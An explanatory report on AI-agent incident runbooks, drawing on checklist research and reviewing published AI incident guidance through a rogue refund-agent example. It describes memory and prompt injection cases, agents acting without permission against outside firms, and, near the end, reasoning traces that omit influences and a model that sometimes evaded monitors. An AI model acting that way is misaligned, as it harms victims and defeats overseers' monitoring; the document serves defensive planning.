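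AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), an article in the aviation press, recounts how US accident investigators asked the regulator to set standards for checklist typography, which led NASA to begin its research. A 1992 NASA report by Degani recommends lower-case letters for longer text, strong contrast and typefaces in which similar characters are easy to tell apart. Distinct characters matter to anyone copying an account number or a key from a runbook, because a capital O and a zero can look alike. AIN adds that the researchers also found social reasons why pilots misused or ignored checklists, which better typography would not fix.

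For the refund agent, a runbook's author might revise a first draft like this.

| Draft step | Revised step | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Check that refunds have stopped | Read out how many refunds the payment provider completed in the last five minutes | The responder has to look before she answers |
| Disable payment access if appropriate | In the payment provider's console, revoke the key named "refund-agent" | She knows where to go and which key to revoke |
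| If things get worse, consider wider action | If a refund with no matching request goes out more than five minutes after you revoke the key, go to step 9 | She can tell when to change course |
| Notify the support lead, open a ticket and revoke the key | Revoke the key. Notify the support lead. Open a ticket. | The urgent action comes first |

### Trials in operating theatres and emergency departments

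The best-known trial of emergency checklists took place in a simulated operating theatre. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (Arriaga and colleagues, 2013) describes the trial, and Gawande and colleagues give further details in their report to the US agency that funded the trial. The researchers recruited 17 teams of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists from three hospitals in the Boston area. Stand-ins played the surgeons because few surgeons volunteered (Hoffman, *Crisis Checklists Improve Management of Rarely Occurring Events*).

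Each team faced a series of crises, such as a cardiac arrest, a massive haemorrhage or a severe allergic reaction. It handled a randomly assigned half of them with a set of checklists and the other half from memory. The checklists were printed cards with actions, drugs and doses, and a section headed "Have we considered?" Three doctors watched the recordings and scored each of 47 key steps as done or not done.

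In 106 simulated crises, the teams missed 6 per cent of the critical steps with checklists and 23 per cent without them. After the researchers adjusted for the hospital, the scenario and learning or fatigue over the day, the risk of missing a step with a checklist was 0.28 times the risk without one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.42. All 17 teams did better with the checklists.

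The set also had checklists for patients with dangerously low blood pressure or low oxygen and no diagnosis, similar to the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants. One scenario began with both conditions and no known cause, and then the patient's heart slowed. The researchers pooled its results with those of a haemorrhage scenario, and teams again missed significantly fewer steps with checklists. This is encouraging for an AI runbook that starts from symptoms, although the pooled result doesn't show how much each scenario contributed.

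*Medical crisis checklists in the emergency department* (Dryver, Lundager Forberg and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in four working emergency departments in Sweden. Teams on shift treated a manikin in their own resuscitation rooms, had to find real equipment, and could consult pocketbooks and the internet as usual. A large screen showed the checklist to everyone, and a nurse or medical secretary managed it. The trial covered eight crises, with 41 teams and 76 simulations. Within 15 minutes, teams carried out a median of 38.8 per cent of the recommended interventions without a checklist and 85.7 per cent with one.

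The gap was wider than in Boston, probably because the Swedish researchers chose patients who did not respond to the usual first treatment. Nearly all the teams knew the first treatment and gave it, but they lacked a second or third. Without a checklist, teams did almost nothing new after the tenth minute, and 12 of the 38 simulations ended because the team had run out of ideas, compared with four of 38 with a checklist. Teams without a checklist also missed simple measures. When a patient had rising pressure in the skull, none of these five teams raised the head of the bed, while all four teams with a checklist did. Of the 15 dangerous or inappropriate interventions that reviewers recorded, 14 happened without a checklist.

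Teams without the checklist looked something up in 26 of their 38 simulations, but this did little to narrow the gap between them and the teams that had it. Dryver and colleagues point out that general references may recommend a drug the department does not stock, or use a different name from the local one. Their checklists gave the local name, the dose, the rate and where staff kept the drug. The equivalent in an AI runbook is the address of the right console and the name of someone who has permission to use it.

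Both trials measured whether teams carried out the recommended steps, and neither could show whether patients would have survived. Dryver and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a list and then scoring them on its contents may look circular. They reply that real crises are too rare and dangerous for such a trial, and that the checklists might have made no difference if the teams had already known the steps or had been struggling with something else. This reply is fair for medicine, where checklist items come from established treatment guidelines. AI incident response has no comparable body of tested treatments, so a team could complete every step of a runbook and gain little.

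The Swedish teams also knew the diagnosis from the start, and an investigator opened the correct checklist for them. The trial therefore did not test whether a team can work out what is wrong or find the right list among many. Teams could not call for help. Of the 31 doctors, 25 were still in specialist training. The researchers found no link between a doctor's experience and the team's performance, but they had only five specialists to compare.

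There is much less evidence from real operations. Gawande and colleagues surveyed staff at two US hospital organisations six to nine months after the organisations put crisis checklists in their operating theatres. Of the 645 people who answered, 110 (17 per cent) had used the checklists in at least one case, sometimes for teaching or planning. Only 19 per cent of the staff replied, and people who had used the checklists may have been more likely to do so. Without a count of the crises in those months, the figure can't show how often teams used a checklist when they needed one.

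Even in the Boston simulator, some participants picked up a checklist and then put it down mid-crisis. Others asked who should read it, who could call for it, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. Later two-hour training sessions raised the share of staff who felt comfortable reading the steps aloud from 64 to 91 per cent. Preparing the checklists also helped the hospitals find missing equipment, and one set up a single alert that summoned the people and supplies for a given emergency.

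### When the emergency differs from the checklist

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of birds soon after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. About three and a half minutes later the captain ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2010) found that the checklist the crew had used, which was written for a failure of both engines, did not fully apply to the situation but was the most applicable one they had.

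The checklist had three parts and filled three pages. According to *A320, vicinity LaGuardia New York USA, 2009*, a summary of the investigation, its designers had assumed that the engines would fail above 20,000 feet, where a crew has many minutes to glide while trying to restart them. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration, records that Flight 1549 never rose above about 3,060 feet. The checklist's guidance for a forced landing or ditching started from 3,000 feet, so the crew needed it almost as soon as the first officer began part one. He completed most of part one and had no time to start the other two.

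According to the NTSB, he also spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to relight the engines, roughly a sixth of the time available. The attempts could not have worked, because fuel was still burning in both engines and the problem was damage that the pilots could not see from the cockpit. The NTSB considered it unreasonable to expect pilots to diagnose complex engine problems correctly in such circumstances.

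The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small backup turbine that generates electricity, before he asked for the checklist. According to AIN (2010), the investigators believed this improved the outcome because it secured electrical power and kept the flight computers' stall protection working. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to write a checklist for a double engine failure at low altitude, which it thought the crew would have been more likely to complete.

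In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the difficulty was recognising which procedure applied. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'*. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. It assumed that pilots would recognise the effect as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault in which the tail surface that trims the aircraft moves without a command. It also assumed that they would then switch off the electric motor that drives this surface, a response pilots learned by heart.

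In a typical stabiliser runaway, the stabiliser keeps moving. MCAS moved it for several seconds, stopped when the pilot corrected it, and started again shortly afterwards. The bad sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as airspeed and altitude alerts, each of which could point to a different procedure. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) concludes, in a passage quoted by Aerospace America, that the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had moved the stabiliser in its simulator tests but had not reproduced the accompanying alerts.

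AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the regulator had assumed. He stressed that the NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' own actions. The second crew had a problem besides recognising the fault. Ethiopian investigators reported in April 2019 that the crew did switch off the electric motor, but found that they could not move the stabiliser by hand and turned the power back on.

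An AI runbook can fail at the same point if its title names a cause. An engineer who sees 140 strange refunds has no reason to open a document called "Prompt injection", and if she does open it, she may lose time looking for an injected instruction that isn't there. A title like "Refunds without matching requests" describes what she can see. The MAX accidents suggest that the runbook's author should also consider what else will be on her screen. A fault in the refund agent might also trigger a fraud alert, a budget warning and complaints in the chat queue, and each could lead her to a different runbook.

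### What reactor crews had to work out for themselves

Symptom-based procedures are supposed to let a crew act before it has a diagnosis. In *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994) tested whether crews could handle difficult cases just by reading and following each step, or whether they also had to work out for themselves what the plant was doing and plan around it. Roth and Mumaw worked at Westinghouse, and Lewis worked at the NRC, which commissioned the study.

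The researchers ran two emergencies on training simulators at two plants, with slightly different versions at each plant. In one emergency, water escaped from the high-pressure primary circuit into a connected system built for lower pressure. In the other, the steam generators lost their water supply while a relief valve on the pressurizer was leaking, much as happened at Three Mile Island. Up to 11 crews of on-shift operators and other qualified staff took part at each plant, which gave 38 cases to analyse from video and partial transcripts.

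Every version contained something the procedures did not fully cover. In the first plant's leak, one step was to identify and isolate the leak, with no explanation of how. The second plant had a suitable procedure, but the transitions between procedures did not always lead to it. Most crews looked for the leak themselves, using system diagrams and alarm printouts. They also tried to keep moving through the official steps to reach the procedure for cooling and depressurizing the plant. Some crews noticed that the steps had led them into an unproductive loop and found another route, which they could do only because they understood the purpose of the procedures.

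The leaking relief valve was harder to spot because the crews were already cooling the plant, which could explain some of the falling readings. To find the leak, the operators had to notice that the readings had fallen further than the cooling could account for. Most crews managed it, although the procedures did not help them with that fault.

Crews did less well with a step that left the decision to them. In one version of the lost water supply, a caution allowed operators to start a safety system by hand if conditions "degraded". Starting it would have helped with the leak but might have delayed the return of cooling through the steam generators. Most crews did not realise the choice was theirs, and few showed signs of weighing the two effects. The majority let conditions worsen until they met a criterion that came with explicit instructions. People who are used to precise steps may overlook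 a vague one, which is a good reason to put a number in a branch condition wherever the author can justify it.

In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10 per cent, had trouble finding the source of the problem and responding to it. The study shows that qualified operators still needed to understand the plant, even with procedures developed over years of engineering. The researchers had chosen hard scenarios, so the results can't be used to estimate how often crews struggle in ordinary emergencies. They also had no comparison group working without procedures, so the study is not evidence against symptom-based procedures, which kept the crews working on the most urgent tasks while they thought about the leak.

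The refund engineer will probably need to do more of this work than they did, because her runbook will be newer and the system less familiar. She could keep working through the steps while a colleague investigates Friday's edit to the prompt, using diagrams of the agent's tools and permissions. The two would need to keep talking, since Roth and colleagues found that crews sometimes had to combine what several members knew before they could make sense of the situation.

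### Following the steps, leaving them and planning the exit

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) contrasts two views of procedures. In the first, safety comes from people following the rules, and departures are errors to prevent. In the second, procedures are resources, and applying them to a particular situation takes skill and judgement. Dekker argues that the operator faces a double bind. She has failed to adapt if she follows steps that do not fit, but her adaptation has failed if she changes them and things go wrong. Investigators can usually tell afterwards which course would have worked, but the operator has to choose without that knowledge.

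Nuclear operators have failed both by not adapting and by intervening wrongly. Some crews in simulators waited for an explicit criterion while the plant got worse. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back an automatic cooling system because they misunderstood the state of the plant. The captain of flight 1549, however, was right to turn on backup power before the checklist called for it. Always following the written steps would have kept the cooling water running at Three Mile Island, but it might also have delayed the backup power on flight 1549.

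Dekker therefore opposes simply pressing people harder to comply. He thinks organisations should find out why practice differs from the written procedure and help operators get better at judging when to adapt. Critics of this approach worry that it excuses rule-breaking. Norsk Industri, an industry federation, accepts in *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done”* that work always differs from the plan, but denies that this justifies ignoring the rules. It wants workers to follow them, and to speak up when they can't. This is sensible when workers have time to speak up and someone to tell, both of which the crew of flight 1549 largely lacked.

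Another reply to Dekker is that better procedures would put people in the double bind less often. After flight 1549, the NTSB recommended that guidelines for emergency checklists address "opt outs or gates", which are points where a crew should leave a checklist, or part of one, that no longer suits the situation. Because the exit is written into the checklist, the crew does not have to decide under pressure whether it is allowed to leave. The recommendation also covers the length of checklists and the order of critical items, such as the one for the auxiliary power unit.

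A gate works only if it depends on something the crew can see. "If the engines are too damaged to restart, go to the ditching steps" would have been useless on flight 1549, because the pilots could not know the extent of the damage. "If you are below 3,000 feet, go to the ditching steps" would have been easy to apply, since they could read their altitude. A time limit on restart attempts would also have worked. For the refund agent, "if the prompt edit caused the fault, restore Thursday's version" depends on something the engineer cannot see. A better gate is "if unmatched refunds continue for five minutes after you revoke the key, stop looking for the cause and shut down the agent", which the engineer can apply without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

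Training can teach people why a step is there, so that they can recognise when it can no longer do its job, as the better simulator crews did when they escaped the loop. The engineer should know that she is revoking the key to stop money leaving the account. If payments continue through another key, she should then see at once that the step has not achieved this, even if the runbook has no gate for that case.

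The evidence for gates is weaker than the evidence for checklists. The NTSB recommended gates after studying one accident, and neither medical trial tested them, because the teams had checklists that suited their emergencies. Gates also catch only the mismatches their author anticipated. For the others, a runbook can state who may approve a departure from the steps and how many minutes the responder should try to reach that person before acting on her own judgement.

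## What published guidance tells AI incident responders to do

Suppose the retailer never wrote a runbook, and its engineer looks for published guidance while the refunds are still going out. She would find three main documents: a framework from an industry group (October 2025), an approach book from Japan's AI safety institute (January 2026), and ten practices from three US agencies (October 2026). Any of them could help her employer prepare, but they would help her much less on Sunday evening, because they mostly describe what an organisation should be able to do and leave the organisation to write the steps itself.

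### The Coalition for Secure AI's framework

The Coalition for Secure AI comes closest to writing for the person on call. An engineer following its workflow would first confirm that the refunds are a security incident, classify them by type of attack, and identify the affected components, users and data. She would then collect logs, prompts, model versions and records of tool use before containing the incident, removing its cause and gradually restoring service.

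This order suits an attack that someone has recognised, but the refunds may not be an attack. A responder who must classify them before containing them is much like a reactor operator before 1979, who had to identify the event before choosing a procedure.

The coalition's containment advice is easier to use because it is arranged by system type. For a plain language model, it suggests stricter input checks, content filters and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how much the output varies. If the model has a memory, responders reset it, isolate sessions and purge the conversation history. If the model retrieves documents, they quarantine the source, and if it is an agent, they disable tools and tighten permissions. The engineer knows which of these parts her agent has, even though she doesn't know what went wrong. But the coalition also tells responders to focus containment on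 the specific attack vector, which she doesn't know yet.

It also tells them to take forensic copies before containment. That is right for the agent's memory, but waiting for copies before revoking the payment key would be a mistake, because revoking a key erases nothing and every minute of copying costs the retailer money. A runbook for this agent should therefore specify which actions need a copy first.

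For anything more specific, the coalition expects organisations to write their own playbooks. Its template has six parts:

- the type of incident
- how to detect it
- how to judge its severity and whom to notify
- a checklist for containment
- procedures for removing the cause and recovering
- a communication plan with messages approved in advance

For the first part, the retailer could enter a symptom, such as "refunds without matching requests", instead of a cause.

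In the coalition's sample table of responsibilities, the incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer carries out both tasks. For statements to outsiders, the legal team is accountable, the communications staff do the work, and the commander only advises. The table doesn't cover what happens if the commander is unavailable, but the coalition asks organisations to set decision thresholds in advance and to make clear who may disable or roll back a system.

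### One sample playbook from the alert to the end

One of the coalition's sample playbooks covers memory injection, in which an attacker plants entries in an agent's memory that mislead it later. Suppose someone has planted a note in the refund agent's memory saying that customers who mention a late parcel have already asked for their money back. The playbook would work like this:

1. A program that watches the memory flags the note, for example because it links a harmless request to an unusual action.
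2. The responder decides whether the note is suspicious. If she decides it is not, the playbook ends.
3. If the note is suspicious, she suspends access to that part of the memory and isolates the session from customers.
4. She alerts the AI security team and sends it a snapshot of the memory, the logs and the queries she suspects.
5. The team compares the note with earlier, harmless entries to confirm the injection.
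6. The team deletes or relabels the note. If the attack has affected how the agent plans, they reset or retrain it.
7. They record the incident, and the playbook ends.

This sequence is sensible if the cause is in the memory and the program finds it. It even isolates the session before anyone has confirmed the diagnosis. But it doesn't include revoking the payment key or checking with the payment provider that money has stopped leaving the account. It also omits testing the agent before customers get it back, although the coalition's general workflow calls for verification criteria and approvals at that point.

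The "no" branch is a bigger problem. If Friday's prompt edit caused the refunds, the engineer finds nothing suspicious in the memory, and the playbook ends while money is still going out. A Westinghouse-type procedure would list her next step in its right-hand column.

The sample playbook for prompt injection also ends if nobody detects an injection. If someone does, the responder has to identify where the malicious text came from before choosing a response. If it came from a user, she suspends the session. If it came from retrieved material, she filters that material, and if it came from a compromised agent configuration, she takes the agent offline. A hidden instruction in an order note would probably count as retrieved material, so she would filter the note and leave the agent running with its payment key. She would then alert the security team and log the incident, but the playbook includes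 no recovery step.

### Japan's approach book

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is a conceptual framework, and the institute expects implementation guides and procedures to come later. The framework extends existing security response rather than replacing it. Its intended readers include executives, security teams, system administrators and policymakers.

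The institute assesses an AI system by two criteria. *Observability* is how well people can monitor the basis of the system's decisions, its internal state and its data flows in real time. *Controllability* is how well they can limit the effects of its autonomous behaviour. Together, the criteria give four situations.

| | People can control the system | People cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
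| **People can observe the system** | The ideal, in which they can contain an incident and recover quickly | Limited control, in which they recognise the problem but cannot intervene |
| **People cannot observe the system** | Limited observation, in which they cannot find the cause and may do too much | An unmanaged situation, the most dangerous of the four |

The refund agent is mostly a case of limited observation, because the engineer can stop the payments but can't see why the agent is making them. The PocketOS deletion was closer to a case of limited control, because people could work out afterwards what the agent had done but had only nine seconds to stop it.

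A company could usefully place each of its agents in this grid before an incident. However, the grid has a single rating for observability, and the retailer can observe its refunds far better than the model's internal state. That difference matters to responders, so the retailer would do better to rate the two separately.

The institute also warns that people may not recognise an AI incident as one when it happens. It says that in many cases the usual security process detects a cybersecurity incident, and later analysis points to the AI system. The first responder may therefore be a security analyst using an ordinary runbook for stolen credentials, which should include criteria for switching to the agent's runbook.

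An appendix gives a confirmation flow for the chief AI officer. The institute expects such executives to use the book to understand why AI incidents need separate preparation and to set policy, but on-call engineers would still need their own instructions.

### The ten US practices

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote their practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA singled out agents that are not yet deployed and have reduced safeguards. Companies that deploy agents, such as the retailer, may also use the practices.

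The agencies group the practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the agencies give no stage or practice priority over the others, so a responder would have to decide the order of work herself rather than follow the numbering.

Much of the work comes before an incident. According to lawyers writing in the National Law Review, the agencies expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The agencies ask operators to restrict each agent's access and to define its security boundary and scope of action. Responders need this definition because a monitor can report that an agent has exceeded its limits only if those limits have been defined. The refund agent, for example, might be allowed to send refunds only for orders with an open request.

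For detection, the agencies advise operators to monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. Operators should also place *canaries*, such as a decoy password that no task requires, whose use shows that an agent has left its permitted area. The agent must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs, and operators should treat its output as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?*, a French news article, reports that the agencies also advise using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check one another.

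Under the evidence practice, operators keep more than ordinary application logs usually hold. This includes model weights, intermediate versions from training, the agent's runtime environment, and network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. Operators also keep the actions and tool calls the system rejected. Rejected calls could be especially useful in the refund agent's case. If the agent had tried two blocked payment routes before finding an open one, the engineer would have reason to worry about its other credentials.

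The logs need reliable timestamps and protection against tampering, and they should be complete enough to reconstruct each step the agent took. People then verify the key facts, and models from outside the agent's family cross-check them. The retailer could keep its own logs and prompts, but because it rents the model, it would need the vendor to preserve the weights.

The agencies want the affected run of an agent to shut down automatically and operators to pause similar agents. Clubic reports that the scope of this pause depends on severity. If the retailer used the same model in an agent that handles exchanges, the engineer would have to consider pausing that agent too. Operators also revoke the credentials the agent used, rebuild compromised environments, and look for anything the agent left behind that could restart it or restore its access.

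According to The Vanguard USA, the shutdown policies should cover unintended activity, control failures, and monitors that stop working or show signs of tampering. The monitor condition is useful when the cause is unknown, because responders can check a monitor's status without knowing anything about the model. For example, if the program that compares refunds with requests stops reporting, the retailer can no longer tell whether the agent is within its scope, which is reason enough to suspend payments.

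The word "uninstructed" in the definition of a control incident is harder to apply. In an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust and relayed by Lebanon24, an expert at the company objects that responders often don't know an agent's intent during an incident. They do have an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions, so he thinks they should first ask whose credentials the agent used. BeyondTrust sells products for managing credentials, but the advice is sound for the refund agent, because the engineer can find out which key the agent is using to send the money long before she can rule out a hidden instruction. She can also use the shutdown steps without deciding whether the event meets the definition. The definition matters more when the company decides how to report the event.

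### Whom to tell, and by when

Under the US practices, an operator notifies everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target, and sends their responders timelines and transcripts. It also makes any reports the law requires. The agencies then invite it to voluntarily share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Where appropriate, the operator tells the public as early as feasible.

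NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Developers, researchers and governments share safety information continuously so that others can learn from it. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated public authority. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* is about voluntary information sharing rather than containment.

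The Coalition for Secure AI names several laws with strict reporting deadlines and advises organisations to consult lawyers. For runbook writers, the table lists the main deadlines as enacted.

| Law | Whom it binds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Organisations that decide how and why to use personal data | 72 hours after learning of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk |
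| NIS2 Directive, EU | Larger organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and digital infrastructure | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report in a month |
| HIPAA, US | Healthcare providers and health insurers | At most 60 days to tell affected patients |
| AI Act, EU | Providers of high-risk AI systems, once those duties apply | 15 days for most serious incidents, ten after a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
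| SB 53, California | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers of frontier models, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

Most of these would not apply to the 140 refunds. The two state laws bind companies that develop frontier models, and a refund agent would not normally count as high-risk in the EU. The GDPR would apply if the retailer had European customers and the agent had also revealed their order histories. Start dates and thresholds can change, so a lawyer should confirm each entry before it goes into a runbook.

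One of a runbook's first steps could be to have the engineer write down when she first learned of the problem, because several of these periods start when the organisation becomes aware of an incident. The runbook could also give the phone number of the lawyer on call, since the engineer can't be expected to work out which laws apply.

The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, argues that countries lack a common record of incidents and near-misses. It proposes recording the agent's assigned task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. The retailer could reasonably use these five fields as the first page of its own incident log.

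### The organisations an agent harms

The chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar that the US practices overlook the victims of these incidents. He counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, but by his own tally the number is probably above 80. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. He writes that none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent when it was hit, so none belonged to the document's main audience.

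He also finds that the four monitoring layers the agencies list leave out the identities, access grants and tokens that a deployed agent uses to act on other companies' systems. The operator is told to revoke only the credentials under its own control, which leaves the affected company to find and cancel the rest.

His strongest evidence concerns delay. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach of a government portal, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. He says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. An organisation notified after 84 days would therefore have six days to save its earliest records, which would already be gone after four months.

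The agencies did not intend their practices for the organisations that agents harm, but they partly address his complaint by telling operators to notify affected parties and share transcripts. Still, a notice that arrives after three months is little use to responders, and the agencies don't tell them how to act on it. He suggests that responders treat the event as an intrusion, report it as a cybersecurity incident, cancel the agent's access and search for anything it left behind. PocketOS would have needed similar advice and a way to reach Railway on a Saturday.

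### Procedures or management frameworks

| Document | Written for | Incidents covered | Level of detail | What it offers when the cause is unknown | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security teams, engineers, executives and compliance staff | Mostly attacks, with some drift, bias and misuse | Template, table of responsibilities and sample playbooks | Containment by type of system, though the sample playbooks need a suspected cause | Case studies of attacks |
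| Japan AI Safety Institute | Executives, security teams, administrators and policymakers | Unexpected behaviour beyond what an organisation or society will tolerate | Concepts, criteria and scenarios | A warning that responders may suspend too much | Illustrative future scenarios |
| The ten US practices | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Significant uninstructed actions and near-misses | Specific controls with no order of work | Shutdown on observable signs, such as a failed monitor | NIST's testing of frontier models and feedback from an industry task group |

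Of these documents, the coalition's sample playbooks come closest to an operator procedure, because their steps follow a fixed order with branches. They are narrow, though, and fail when the responder's first guess is wrong. The US practices are a list of controls, several of which a runbook author could turn into steps with little change. The Japanese book is a management framework by design.

The last column lists no trial in which responders handled the same incident with and without the guidance, as the medical teams in Boston and Sweden did. The documents may well give good advice, since their writers could draw on real attacks and tests, but that experience doesn't show whether a tired engineer could use them.

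Some of the most practical advice came from NIST's workshop in May 2026. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at AWS, told organisations to build one containment decision tree for an AI system before an incident. It should show what they can isolate without breaking the live service and what damage doing nothing would do. The engineer needs this decision tree on Sunday evening, but her employer, the retailer, has to write it because only the retailer knows what closing its chat service would cost.

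NIST intends to fill part of the gap by revising SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) describes the 2004 original as help for organisations setting up a response function. The current version, completed in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), makes incident response part of overall cybersecurity risk management. The Coalition for Secure AI describes this as a move away from fixed procedural guidance, so another revision along the same lines may not give responders many more steps to follow.

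NIST published the plan in November 2026 in Internal Report 8621, which summarises the workshop. According to ExecutiveGov, participants warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach many connected services, and discussed containment based on an agent's permissions instead. MeriTalk reports that they also worried that agents could fail faster than people can react. NIST plans further guidance on agents and on logging.

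MeriTalk describes two parts under consideration for the revised guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. Part B, which NIST calls only a possibility, would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. If nobody attacked the refund agent, its 140 payments would fall under Part B. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

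## Working out what an AI system is doing from indirect signs

Whichever guidance the retailer follows, its engineer has to infer what the agent is doing from refunds, logs and text. Control engineers call a system *observable* if its internal state can be determined from outside measurements taken over enough time. Two identical tanks that drain into one pipe are not observable if the only meter measures the flow in that pipe, because the readings show how much water the tanks hold in total but not how much is in each.

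The refund agent presents the same problem. Either a planted order note or a misread policy could produce 140 unrequested refunds. Counting more refunds won't distinguish between the two causes, so the engineer needs a different kind of measurement.

A language model's developer can record every number the model computes to produce an answer, but can explain the meaning of only some of them. The retailer rents its model and has neither the numbers nor the explanations, so it has to work out what the model is doing from signs outside it.

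### The water gauge at Fukushima

An indicator can work for decades and then give a false reading in the kind of accident it was built for. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the control room for Unit 1 lost most of its instruments. The crew got the reactor's water-level gauge working again, and at about 9.20 p.m. it showed water 200 millimetres above the top of the fuel. According to a later analysis by the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, the water had fallen below the top of the fuel about three hours earlier, and the core was already badly damaged.

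The gauge compared the pressure of the water in the reactor vessel with that of a column of water in a separate reference pipe, which had to stay full. The smaller the difference, the higher the level it showed. The shortage of water in the reactor heated the containment, and the heat boiled away water in the reference pipe. This shrank the difference, so the gauge showed a healthy level despite the shortage. When workers recalibrated the gauge in May, they found the water was more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

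Other readings that night contradicted the gauge. Radiation rose in the reactor building, and by midnight the containment pressure was above its design limit, which would have been hard to explain if water had been covering the fuel.

For each sign in an AI runbook, the author should therefore ask whether the fault could also corrupt the sign. If the retailer uses the same model to run the refund agent and to check its refunds, one bad model update could cause wrong refunds and make the checker approve them.

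### Outputs, logs and complaints

An AI system's outputs are the easiest signs to collect. A chat message promising a refund shows that the agent made the promise, but not why or whether it would do so again. One normal answer to a test customer is weak evidence that the agent has recovered, because the same question may get a different answer next time.

Tool-call logs record what the agent tried to do. For each call, the harness can store the function, the details the agent supplied, the time and the reply. The engineer could use the log to find the first unrequested refund and see which documents the agent had fetched just before it. The log is less useful for an agent that can run its own code, because one entry reading "run program" may cover hundreds of actions. The log also doesn't show what happened to a request after it reached another company.

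For that she needs the receiving system's log, which in her case is the payment provider's record. This record shows the actual effects, and the agent normally can't change it. It identifies the key used for each payment, but if three agents share a key, it won't show which of them used it. A receiving system may also hold a lot of evidence about an agent without showing whose agent it is. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion in July 2026, it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company still did not know which language model was behind them.

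User reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. But they arrive late, and their number varies from day to day for many reasons, so a small increase is hard to notice. They also depend on whether users notice a fault and mind it. Customers who lose money complain quickly, but those who receive an unexpected refund may not complain at all, so the retailer's chat queue could stay quiet throughout the incident.

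### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can contain information that an action log does not, such as a plan the agent has not yet carried out. If the refund agent's trace quotes an instruction from an order note just before each payment, the note is a likely cause of the refunds. The engineer can test this by removing the note from a test copy and checking whether the refunds stop.

A trace is much weaker evidence that something didn't influence the model. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. The questions were artificial, and the percentages may not apply to newer models or longer tasks. But the result shows that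 something can change a model's answer without appearing in its trace, so the engineer can't rule out a planted note just because the trace doesn't mention one.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had lower monitorability than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that people and programs were less able to detect its behaviour by reading its trace (*Safety overview*, 2026). The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports it across most lengths of output. When instructed in tests to evade OpenAI's monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

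The model's design may be part of the explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra does some of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that press coverage of the design had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited its use.

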